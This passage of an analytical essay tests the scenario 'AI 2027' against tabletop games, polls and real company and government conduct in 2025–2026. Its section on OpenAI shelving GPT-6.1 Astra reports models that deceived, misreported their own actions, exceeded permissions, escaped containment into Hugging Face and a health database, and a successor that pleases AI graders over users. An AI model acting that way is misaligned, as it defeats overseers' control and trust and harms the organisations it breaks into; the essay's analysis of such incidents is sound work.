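The people who take part in these games differ from the people they portray. At least 39 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising included someone who worked in AI development or governance, or was training to. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. AI companies arranged only four. Knowledgeable players make fewer silly moves, but someone playing a president who has spent years thinking about misalignment may understand a warning that a real president would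 ignore.

Organisers can choose players whose experience fits their roles. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), covers three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15–20 senior officials playing Cabinet members in a crisis. Senior officials should have a good idea of how a Cabinet decides, but the exercises were meant to prepare them for AI risks, not to forecast what their governments would do. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes an adaptation of the AI Futures Project's game. Its organisers assigned roles by expertise to players from fields such as government, AI companies and animal agriculture.

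The instructions players receive also affect how they play. Ω Labs asks players to act as their actor realistically would, given its knowledge and incentives, while Adler describes trying to achieve his character's goals. A realistic president may not understand what an AI company has built, and so may do nothing. A player trying to achieve the president's goals will use everything the player knows, and may seize the company in the first turn. Realistic play suits a forecast better, but players have to ignore what they know and their actor doesn't, which is difficult and which the referee can hardly check.

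Some organisers replace composite actors with real people. For a session in Munich, Meetup's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)* lists roles including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Xi Jinping. Players know more about real people than about "the leading company", but most know these men only from the news. If the person playing Altman assumes he would never give up a lead, the session can show what follows from that assumption but can't test it.

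The referee's beliefs influence the outcome of every contested move. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators helped to design the game and pushed its stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. The facilitators also shared lessons with one another, so their reflections aren't independent. In the AI Futures Project's case, a member of the team may referee a session, the sessions inform the team's scenario, and the scenario supplies the starting point and the speed of AI progress for later sessions. If the team is wrong about how quickly governments react, the referee's rulings, the sessions and the scenario could all reflect that mistake.

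A referee could reduce the problem by writing down the odds before each roll, so that others could see which endings depended on those odds. Organisers could also give the same starting point to a referee who disagrees with *AI 2027*. If OpenBrain kept using Agent-4 under both referees, the players' incentives would explain that choice better than the referee's views would.

### A show of hands

Polling people takes minutes instead of hours. In July 2026, on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, in the episode *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks*, Kokotajlo described polling an audience of about 100 people, some 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, an article in the Hungarian magazine Qubit, reports that he asked how many months ahead of its rivals a company will be when it fully automates its AI research, and how much of that lead it would voluntarily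 give up to develop AI more safely. The typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead, which means a slowdown of about one month.

A three-month lead is at the bottom of the 3–9 month range in *AI 2027*. One month of safety work is less than the two or three months it takes to solve alignment in that scenario's slowdown ending. It is also less than *Racing to the Precipice* would predict, since a leader in its model that knows the size of its lead spends at least all of it on safety. A real company would be unsure how far ahead it was and might hold some of its lead in reserve. Its leaders might also think a month was enough.

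The poll is useful because staff at these companies know things that outsiders don't, such as how managers react when safety work delays a launch. They can probably answer the question about giving up a lead better than the one about its size, since rival companies keep their best models secret from them too.

But about 60 of the 100 people weren't from leading companies, and the report doesn't separate the two groups' answers. People who come to hear Kokotajlo may worry about AI more than their colleagues do, and seeing one another's raised hands may have influenced their answers. Even if the 40 or so employees had been a random sample of AI company staff, the margin of error on any percentage would have been about 15 points.

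The typical answer to each question also doesn't show how the two answers are related. Suppose half the audience expects a one-month lead and no slowdown, while the other half expects a five-month lead and would have the company give up two thirds of it to slow down. The average lead is three months and the average share given up is one third, which together suggest a one-month slowdown, but the average slowdown is 1.7 months. A scenario author would want to know whether the people who expect longer leads would also give up more of them, because a short lead with no slowdown and a long lead with a long slowdown need different stories.

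Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that about 1,337 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a public statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. People chose whether to sign, so we can't infer from the number what share of staff agree. But some people working in the AI race evidently want it slowed. Someone who expects the leading company to give up only a month of its lead might sign for that reason, since a government could slow the company's rivals as well.

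Neither the show of hands nor the statement covers which company will lead. A survey on that question would need anonymous answers from a random sample of staff at each company, and would have to allow for their loyalty to their employers. If employees at each of five companies gave their own employer a 40% chance, the five chances would add up to 200%, and a simple average would favour whichever company had the most respondents. Asking staff to rank only their employer's competitors would avoid some of this bias.

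Forecasting questions pose a different difficulty, because someone must be able to settle them. A public ranking of AI models would make that easy, but it covers only released models, so it wouldn't show a lead like OpenBrain's in early 2027. A question about internal models would be closer to what a scenario author needs, but the answer might take years, or a court case, to come out.

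## How real AI companies and governments have behaved in 2025 and 2026

Players in a game and poll respondents can only guess what a company would do with a lead or a dangerous model. By December 2026, companies and governments had made smaller decisions of this kind, so readers can compare their conduct with what *AI 2027* assumes.

### One leader, or several taking turns

*AI 2027* puts one American company 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals. The Epoch Capabilities Index can help check this. It combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, scaled so that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, gets 150. The table shows the best model from each of five companies in Epoch AI's data up to May 2026. The last column converts points into months using OpenAI's rate of about 1.1 points a month over the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

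| Company | Best model | Score | Error range | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 | 3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 | 4 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | 7 |

On these figures the scenario was nearly right about the American companies in May 2026, though the error ranges overlap. In June, according to the news site ProPakistani, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro 160. Anthropic released Fable 5 less than seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, so OpenAI's lead of about three months disappeared in half that time. Anthropic had presumably been working on Fable 5 already, so the gap between the companies was smaller than the gap between their released models.

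The lead has kept changing since then. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked the developers in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. By November, Google had risen from seventh to first on the same index, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had just overtaken it. Later that month, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index.

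Small leads are also hard to measure. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points and Fable 5.1 66. Artificial Analysis then revised its index twice within a week, replacing some tests and adding others. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Fable's lead fell to 57 to 55 and then to a tie at 53, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds models. GPT-4 had about 126 points in the data up to May 2026, but 122 in a chart that the website Globaia updated in November. That shift is larger than the gap between OpenAI and Google in the table.

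Capability tests are becoming too easy to distinguish the strongest models, since two models can both score 100% even if one is much better. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on a test of learning unfamiliar environments and 100% on a test of hacking skill.

Models that tie on an index can also perform differently in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. OpenAI says that Astra beats Fable by 5.5 points on a different test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. Scenario authors care most about which company's AI is best at AI research, and none of these measures was designed to show that.

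This evidence favours the critics of OpenBrain, who said the real companies were closely matched. An author writing in late 2026 could still put one company a month or two ahead, but would struggle to justify a nine-month lead from anything the companies have released.

### How far behind China is

*AI 2027* puts DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026. Several groups have tried to measure the real lag, usually by asking how long ago an American model first reached the same level. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 in spring 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarizes work by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who measures how long after the first comparable closed model each open-weight model appeared.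 *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests, eight of them private.

| Estimate | Models compared with the best closed ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| UK institute, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Open-weight models when their weights came out | 2–6 months |
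| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |

The scenario's figure of six months is in the middle of these estimates, so it looks reasonable. Most of the estimates cover open-weight models rather than Chinese ones, but nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese.

The last row suggests why the estimates differ. Developers can train a model on material resembling a public test, deliberately or not, which raises its score more than its ability. CAISI used two tests whose questions developers hadn't seen, and found that the gap was larger than Epoch AI's average and widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that Artificial Analysis's index showed a steady gap, and suggests that CAISI, as a government body, may have a political agenda. A widening gap would suit an administration that wants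 credit for its export controls, though one that wanted more money for AI might prefer a finding that China was catching up.

Estimates of the lag also differ depending on the date of measurement. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched a Claude model that was 64 days old. On December 3, Kimi was still the best open-weight model and the same Claude model was 93 days old, so the lag had grown by 29 days without anyone's opinion of either model changing. Raschka's figure for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is 130 days, counted from OpenAI's release of a preview of o1 in September 2024. This supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's view that the gap was wider than the month between the full o1 and R1.

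A single result can mislead scenario authors. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, meaning the visible parts of websites and apps. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as overturning estimates that China was 6–12 months behind. Joint tests by the British and American institutes then found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at offensive hacking. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that export controls, immature Chinese chips and an American crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A scenario author who revised their assumptions after each report would, within about four months, have moved DeepCent from level with OpenBrain to up to nine months behind.

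### Leads that outsiders can't see

All these comparisons use released models, so they would miss a lead like the one OpenBrain gets by keeping Agent-2 to itself. A tie between released models therefore doesn't refute the scenario.

Holding back models changes the gap between companies only if they do it to different degrees. If two companies have equally good public models, but one has an internal model five months ahead of its public one and the other's is only two months ahead, the first company is really three months ahead.

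OpenAI certainly had an unreleased model in September 2026, because it had planned to launch it in October and decided not to.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had been releasing models quickly. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, a couple of weeks later. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and was meant to do longer tasks with less human help. On September 28 OpenAI said it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported its own actions, and tended to exceed its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a "trade-off" for anything regarding safety and alignment.

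The company had a developer conference the next day, and the delay left it with no new top model to sell in October. Its next one, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, two and a half to seven weeks later than GPT-6.1 would have. In the meantime, Google and Anthropic both released models that beat GPT-6 Astra on many tests. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue the delay cost, and the company still sold a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

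OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel the launch. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that two OpenAI models had escaped containment over the summer and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that another had got into an Australian health database. A product that exceeded its permissions on customers' computers could have led to lawsuits and lost contracts. A company that cared only about profit might therefore have cancelled the launch, as might one that cared a great deal about safety.

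OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though its closest rival was about level with it in September, which a company that always raced would not have done. This does not necessarily conflict with the racing assumption in *AI 2027*, where companies don't release everything and OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research. Jain described OpenAI's bar as particularly high for models released to users, so the decision leaves open whether OpenAI's own researchers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. Their continued use is closer to what the committee votes on when it considers Agent-4.

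OpenAI provided a better test the week before, when it said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve external tools. This slows development as well as sales, since AI agents get much of their usefulness from tools. OpenAI did it after models had broken into other organisations' systems, when the evidence was public and hard to dispute, whereas OpenBrain's leaders had only circumstantial evidence against Agent-4. OpenAI's decision suggests that a company will make some sacrifice for safety after an incident, but it is weaker evidence of what a company will do when it has only a warning.

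People disagree about how much better the replacement is. OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra as an amazing model that still needed work to make it nice to use. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found it "pretty misaligned" and said it tended to do what an AI grader would like rather than what the user wanted. If he is right, the delay did more to fix the problems OpenAI's tests measured than to fix the model's goals. OpenBrain's quick fixes to Agent-4 in the race ending are a more extreme case of this.

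There may be other shelved models. Outsiders heard of this one because OpenAI confirmed a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. They would be less likely to hear of a company that quietly delayed a model, or one that saw similar results and released its model anyway. One case can show that a company can make such a decision, but not how often it does.

### Selling the best model to some people

AI companies have released some models only to selected customers, whereas scenario authors tend to have a company either release its best model or keep it to itself. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to all its subscribers and Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, for work such as cybersecurity and biomedical research. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum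 ahead of IPO*. OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

Vetting customers loses a company some sales but lets it keep selling a dangerous ability. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sells Agent-3-mini to everyone even after evaluators call it extremely dangerous. A composite company that behaved like the real ones would probably have sold a restricted version to the public and the full version to approved customers, including the government. It would have kept most of the revenue, and outsiders would have known more about what the best models could do, leaving a whistleblower less to reveal.

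Safeguards can also drive customers to competitors. When Hugging Face came under attack, it turned to leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It defended itself with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so it can't vet the people who use them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the British and American institutes found Kimi K3 helped to develop attacks "without pushback". For its successor, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, against 33% for Kimi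 K3. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had (9.5 points out of 57.5) and still released a model much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

Moonshot may have done this out of concern about misuse. It also had a commercial reason, because in late July, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House had hinted at sanctions and at banning American companies from using Chinese models. The size of the cut is consistent with wanting to look responsible while staying competitive, but a purely humanitarian developer might have chosen the same size if it judged that a bigger cut would ruin the model for defenders too.

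### Evidence that companies do race

In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red". Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's latest model within weeks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had followed. OpenAI hurried out GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1 (Buntz, 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*). This closely resembles OpenBrain releasing a model when rivals catch up, except that OpenBrain has something better in reserve.

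The companies' written policies also leave them room to race. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs, to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company with such a rule fits the second payoff table in the first section, because it prefers to be careful if others are and to compete if they aren't. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and that adjusting wouldn't meaningfully add to them, which makes the clause harder to invoke. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that it doesn't always match its least careful competitor.

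In September 2026, Anthropic's leaders called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman backed them. OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models that same month. Given the first payoff table in the first section, we would expect this even if these leaders were sincere. A call to slow down is easy to make and doesn't distinguish a company that would keep to an agreement from one that would hope to benefit when others did. A company would give better evidence of its intentions by proposing inspections of its own datacenters.

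### Money, owners and the law

RedMonk sorts companies by how they pay for AI, according to @IT's summary of its analysis. Google and Meta have very profitable advertising businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on investors who value them at close to a trillion dollars, so they have to keep growing and sell their models at a profit. Smaller open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are in an even harder position, though China supports them through a state fund of about $8 billion and other means.

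This difference is why SE Gyges argued that Google would be less likely than OpenBrain to sell its best model. So far Google has sold Gemini 4 much as its rivals sell their models. But nobody has reported that evaluators gave Google the kind of warning about Gemini 4 that OpenBrain gets about Agent-3-mini, so Gyges's claim remains untested. The money may matter more when a release is delayed. Seven weeks without a new top model would hardly affect Alphabet's accounts, but they might matter a good deal to a company trying to justify a huge valuation.

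Going public adds to this pressure. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, became the first major Chinese AI developer to do so when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. CAISI reports that its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by mid-July. That is more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million, a price that makes sense only if investors expect enormous growth. A company valued this way has a lot to lose by announcing that it will stop for six months. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, when it expected to go public. The Hindustan Times saw the release as building momentum for the listing, but it was also a response to Google's Gemini 4, so we can't tell from the timing which motive counted for more.

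A company is easier to model once it is publicly listed, because it must then tell investors about its revenue, spending and main risks, and its executives can be sued for misleading them. A scenario author would still learn more about the company's costs than about what its chief executive would do with Agent-4.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public-benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of others their conduct affects. This protects directors who delay a model for safety from the argument that they should have maximized profit, but it doesn't require them to delay. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance. Scenario authors can therefore assume that the status widens leaders' choices, but they still need to estimate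 what those leaders want. At Meta, that mostly means estimating what Mark Zuckerberg wants, because he controls most of the votes.

Open-weight developers have become less open as their models improve. Meta, once the best-known American open-weight developer, did not release the weights of Muse Spark. Moonshot attached stricter licence terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor. Developers are also taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, and according to RedMonk their reasons have shifted from safety reviews to business. Alexander expected governments to push these companies to be less open, but in 2026 the companies seem to have done so for commercial reasons before governments forced them to.

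### How the American government treated a leading company

*AI 2027* assumes that the leading company wants a good relationship with the executive branch and mostly has one. Anthropic's experience in 2026 was very different. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that talks between the company and the Pentagon collapsed in February, President Trump banned federal agencies from using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued, and in March a judge blocked the ban as "First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for speech. In April an appeals court sided with the military.

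Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later the government ordered it to bar foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using them, and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreigners from other users, so it shut off access for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government used its export powers and cited national security, but it didn't publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). It lifted the controls at the end of June, after nearly three weeks, in what Bove called a fragile truce (2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

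At the time, Fable 5 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index. A government that wanted above all to help its leading company win would be unlikely to take that company's best product off the market. Officials may have wanted to keep an advantage away from China, since the order targeted foreigners, or to discipline a company that had defied them. An author who assumed only that the White House wants to beat China would have predicted neither the February ban nor the June order.

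Different parts of the US government also acted inconsistently. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the National Security Agency was reportedly using an early version of Mythos in April despite the Pentagon's label, while the civilian cybersecurity agency had no access to it. At the same time, Trump was saying that a deal with Anthropic was possible. A court had acted within weeks, although *AI 2027* treats the courts as too slow to matter. That court was restraining the government, and no court stopped a company from building anything.

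The German broadcaster DW reported that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A limited release in 2026 may therefore reflect a company's caution, its business plan or a government request, and outsiders often can't tell which.

Officials talked about competition with China as the racing assumption predicts. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued after Kimi K3 that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. But when the White House raised the idea of banning Chinese models, much of the American technology industry objected. By the end of the week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models, including Google and OpenAI, which joined a day late. Anthropic did not join them at that point. It has long argued that open-weight models lack safeguards, but it also competes with them for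 customers, so its position could equally reflect concern about misuse or self-interest.

### Talks with China and the European Union's new powers

The American and Chinese governments also began to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control.

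Two governments racing each other on AI would have reasons to hold these talks. Talking requires little of them, a channel for incidents protects both from accidents, and neither has accepted any limit on its datacenters or let in an inspector. By the standard of scenario scrutiny, the talks haven't yet changed what either side would gain by building faster. They do make it more plausible for a scenario set in 2028 to open with a channel already in place between the two capitals.

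Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other systems.

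In 2026, the fictional OpenBrain has $35 billion in revenue and spends $40 billion on computing. The largest possible fine would be about $1 billion, or roughly nine days of its computing budget. No company that thought it was weeks from automating AI research would stop for that. Losing European customers would hurt more, but a company could avoid that by using a model only in-house, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption would cover such in-house testing. Leaving Europe in the background is therefore defensible for the final months of the race, but less so for the years before, when companies sell what they build.

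### Before AI research is automated

People still did much of the work of AI research during the events above. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, greeted GPT-6 Astra as the "Automated AI Research Intern" he had wanted. Epoch AI concluded in October that AI could not yet automate AI research. It had tested whether two models could match a recent training method developed by humans, which the models hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

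OpenAI's decision could have set back its top product by seven weeks at most. If AI were multiplying the speed of research by 25, as it is for OpenBrain in August 2027, a company that stopped work for seven weeks would lose about 40 months of ordinary progress. A chief executive who accepts a delay today might refuse one under those conditions. A government that let a company recover its product in three weeks might also refuse to return control of something it believed could decide a war.

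Mistakes also become more serious, and leaders who have watched their own models break into other organisations may be more easily frightened than OpenBrain's are. The 2026 cases don't show which effect will be stronger. The decisions most like the one in *AI 2027* are about models that a company uses only internally, such as taking one away from its own researchers because of a warning sign. No company has announced doing this. If one has, outsiders would probably learn of it from a leak, as the public does in the story.

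## Scoring a scenario's actors against events

*AI 2027* dates its events, so its authors could start grading it long before anyone builds superintelligence. They graded it in February and August 2026 and learned a good deal about how fast AI is moving compared with their story, but much less about whether they had modelled the right actors.

### Pace as a score

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, turned each quantitative prediction into a pace. A pace of 1 means reality is moving as fast as the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had AI's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, so AI made about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

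There were 15 such predictions. Their mean pace was 75% and their median 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider less central than what AI can do. They therefore averaged within each category first, which gave 58–66%, and reported about 65%. They later noted that by July 2026 the figure was more like 75%, and in August they put it at 70–90%.

Some of that rise came from AI companies' continued revenue growth. The team also dropped some old predictions in August, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-bench miss no longer pulled the average down. Dropping them makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but not for judging how accurate the scenario was.

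A low pace score can also come from a wrong starting point instead of a wrong speed. The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo explained in the comments on the blog Second Thoughts that the team had since lowered its estimate of how large the speedup was in early 2025, when the story begins. The speedup has grown about as fast as the team expected, but from a lower level.

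Another way to grade a scenario is to count how many of its claims came true. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) does this for Kokotajlo's 2021 story. Of its 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. One of the 9 predictions for 2022 was wrong, compared with 5 of the 16 for 2024. Counting suits claims about actors better than measuring pace does, because an action such as nationalising a company has no rate of progress to compare with the forecast.

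### How many of the grades concern actors

Lifland and Kokotajlo's five takeaways from their numbers covered capability (benchmark scores, the length of coding tasks AI can do, and the speedup of research), money and computing power, but not what any company or government decided.

Besides the numbers, they commented on nine passages of the story. Six comments were about what AIs can do or how they behave. They noted, for example, that personal-assistant agents did struggle to find users and that coding agents did become more autonomous. The other three were about companies and are the first three rows of this table. The remaining rows come from the August grading in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which reached the part of the story where governments begin to matter.

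| Claim about an actor in *AI 2027* | Verdict |
|---|---|
| American rivals are 3–9 months behind OpenBrain | Wrong: the lead looked more like 0–2 months |
| The company keeps updating its models after training | Right |
| The company has a written specification for its AI's behaviour | Right, but already true in April 2025 |
| China pools its AI projects around one company in mid-2026 | Apparently hasn't happened |
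| DeepCent is about six months behind | "Basically right" |
| OpenBrain is secure against criminal gangs and insiders | Doubtful, judging by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The size of DeepCent's computing budget | Not graded, for lack of data |

Of the three claims about companies graded in February, only one was both about an actor and hard to get right, and it was wrong. Lifland told Filan on the AXRP podcast that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when drafting began in early 2024, and the team assumed this would stay roughly the same. By publication the race looked closer, but changing the lead would have meant changing much of the story. Lifland now thinks they could have seen it coming. OpenAI had led mostly because it started using far more computing power before anyone else, so its lead was likely to shrink once others had comparable amounts. An author can apply that reasoning to the next scenario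 by forecasting who will have the chips and deriving the lead from that.

The mistake also affects other parts of the plot, much of which depends on OpenBrain's secrecy. Lifland said that a closer race would probably leave a smaller gap between what a company's AI can do internally and what the public sees. One reader of the AI Futures Project's grading speculated that customers now get the best coding agents about a month after the developer does.

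*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* does not grade the motives in the story. In one passage, OpenBrain concentrates on AI research because it wants to beat China and its American competitors. Lifland and Kokotajlo commented that AIs were helping a lot with coding and less with other research, which assesses the AIs, not OpenBrain's motive. A commenter on the LessWrong copy complained that claims about alignment have the same problem, because nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong.

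The verdict on China shows why actors need a separate score. Under the pace method, an event that hasn't happened may only be late. Mid-2026 is about 15 months into the story, so at 75% of the predicted pace, the events set then would be due about 20 months in, at the end of 2026. Some delay would make sense for China, because its leaders act in the story in response to fast AI progress. But if graders always allow for a slower pace, they can excuse a wrong assumption about Beijing for years.

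The claim that DeepCent is six months behind also had no margin of error. On the AI Futures Project's blog, the team supports it with a measured gap of about 7 months. In the copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, the gap is about 4 months, and the team adds that the index probably understates it. In both places, the team considers the claim basically right. That may be fair, but a critic could have called a 4-month gap a miss.

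### Which company is OpenBrain?

To grade a claim about a composite actor, graders have to choose a real company to compare the actor with. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared OpenBrain's revenue and valuation with OpenAI's. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, four months after OpenBrain reached that figure in the story. But the SWE-bench score came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and in August the team judged OpenBrain's security by looking at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The team didn't state a rule for choosing. If graders take each measure from whichever company does best on it, they are comparing OpenBrain with a company stronger than any real one.

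In the comments on Second Thoughts in spring 2026, a reader disputed Lifland's claim that valuation was now "about on trend", up from a pace of 44% in the February grading. The reader objected that OpenAI was worth about $852 billion and Anthropic about $388 billion. Lifland answered that he was comparing current valuations with the $1 trillion that *AI 2027* predicted for April 2026. The reader counted only official prices, whereas Lifland put more trust in secondary markets, where investors trade shares in private companies.

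The official figures are correct. OpenAI (2026) announced its $852 billion valuation on March 31, and Anthropic (2026) announced its $380 billion valuation on February 12. The reader's slightly higher figure for Anthropic came from a list on Yahoo Finance.

| Stand-in for OpenBrain | Valuation | Share of the predicted $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its February funding round | $380 billion | 38% |
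| OpenAI, at its March funding round | $852 billion | 85% |
| Anthropic, in news reports of a new round | $900 billion | 90% |
| Either company, on secondary markets | Slightly over $1 trillion | Just over 100% |

So the scenario was either far too optimistic about the leading company's value or almost exactly right. The funding rounds were also seven weeks apart. According to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion and had grown more than tenfold a year for three years. At that rate, revenue rises by about a third in seven weeks.

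In spring 2026, the leading company was OpenAI by valuation but Anthropic by growth in valuation. Anthropic's valuation had more than doubled from $183 billion in just over five months, while OpenAI's had risen 70% in roughly the same time.

The deadline was unclear too. In a footnote to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion "over the course of 2025", but Lifland later said the deadline was April 2026. OpenAI had reached half that valuation, $500 billion, by the end of 2025 and 85% of it by April 2026. The December 2026 figure is also unclear. It is $2.5 trillion in the February grading, but Lifland later gave $3 trillion.

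After Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, which Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #195*, graders will be able to use its public price on any trading day instead of choosing between prices from funding rounds and secondary markets. They will still have to choose which company to use when scoring an actor.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

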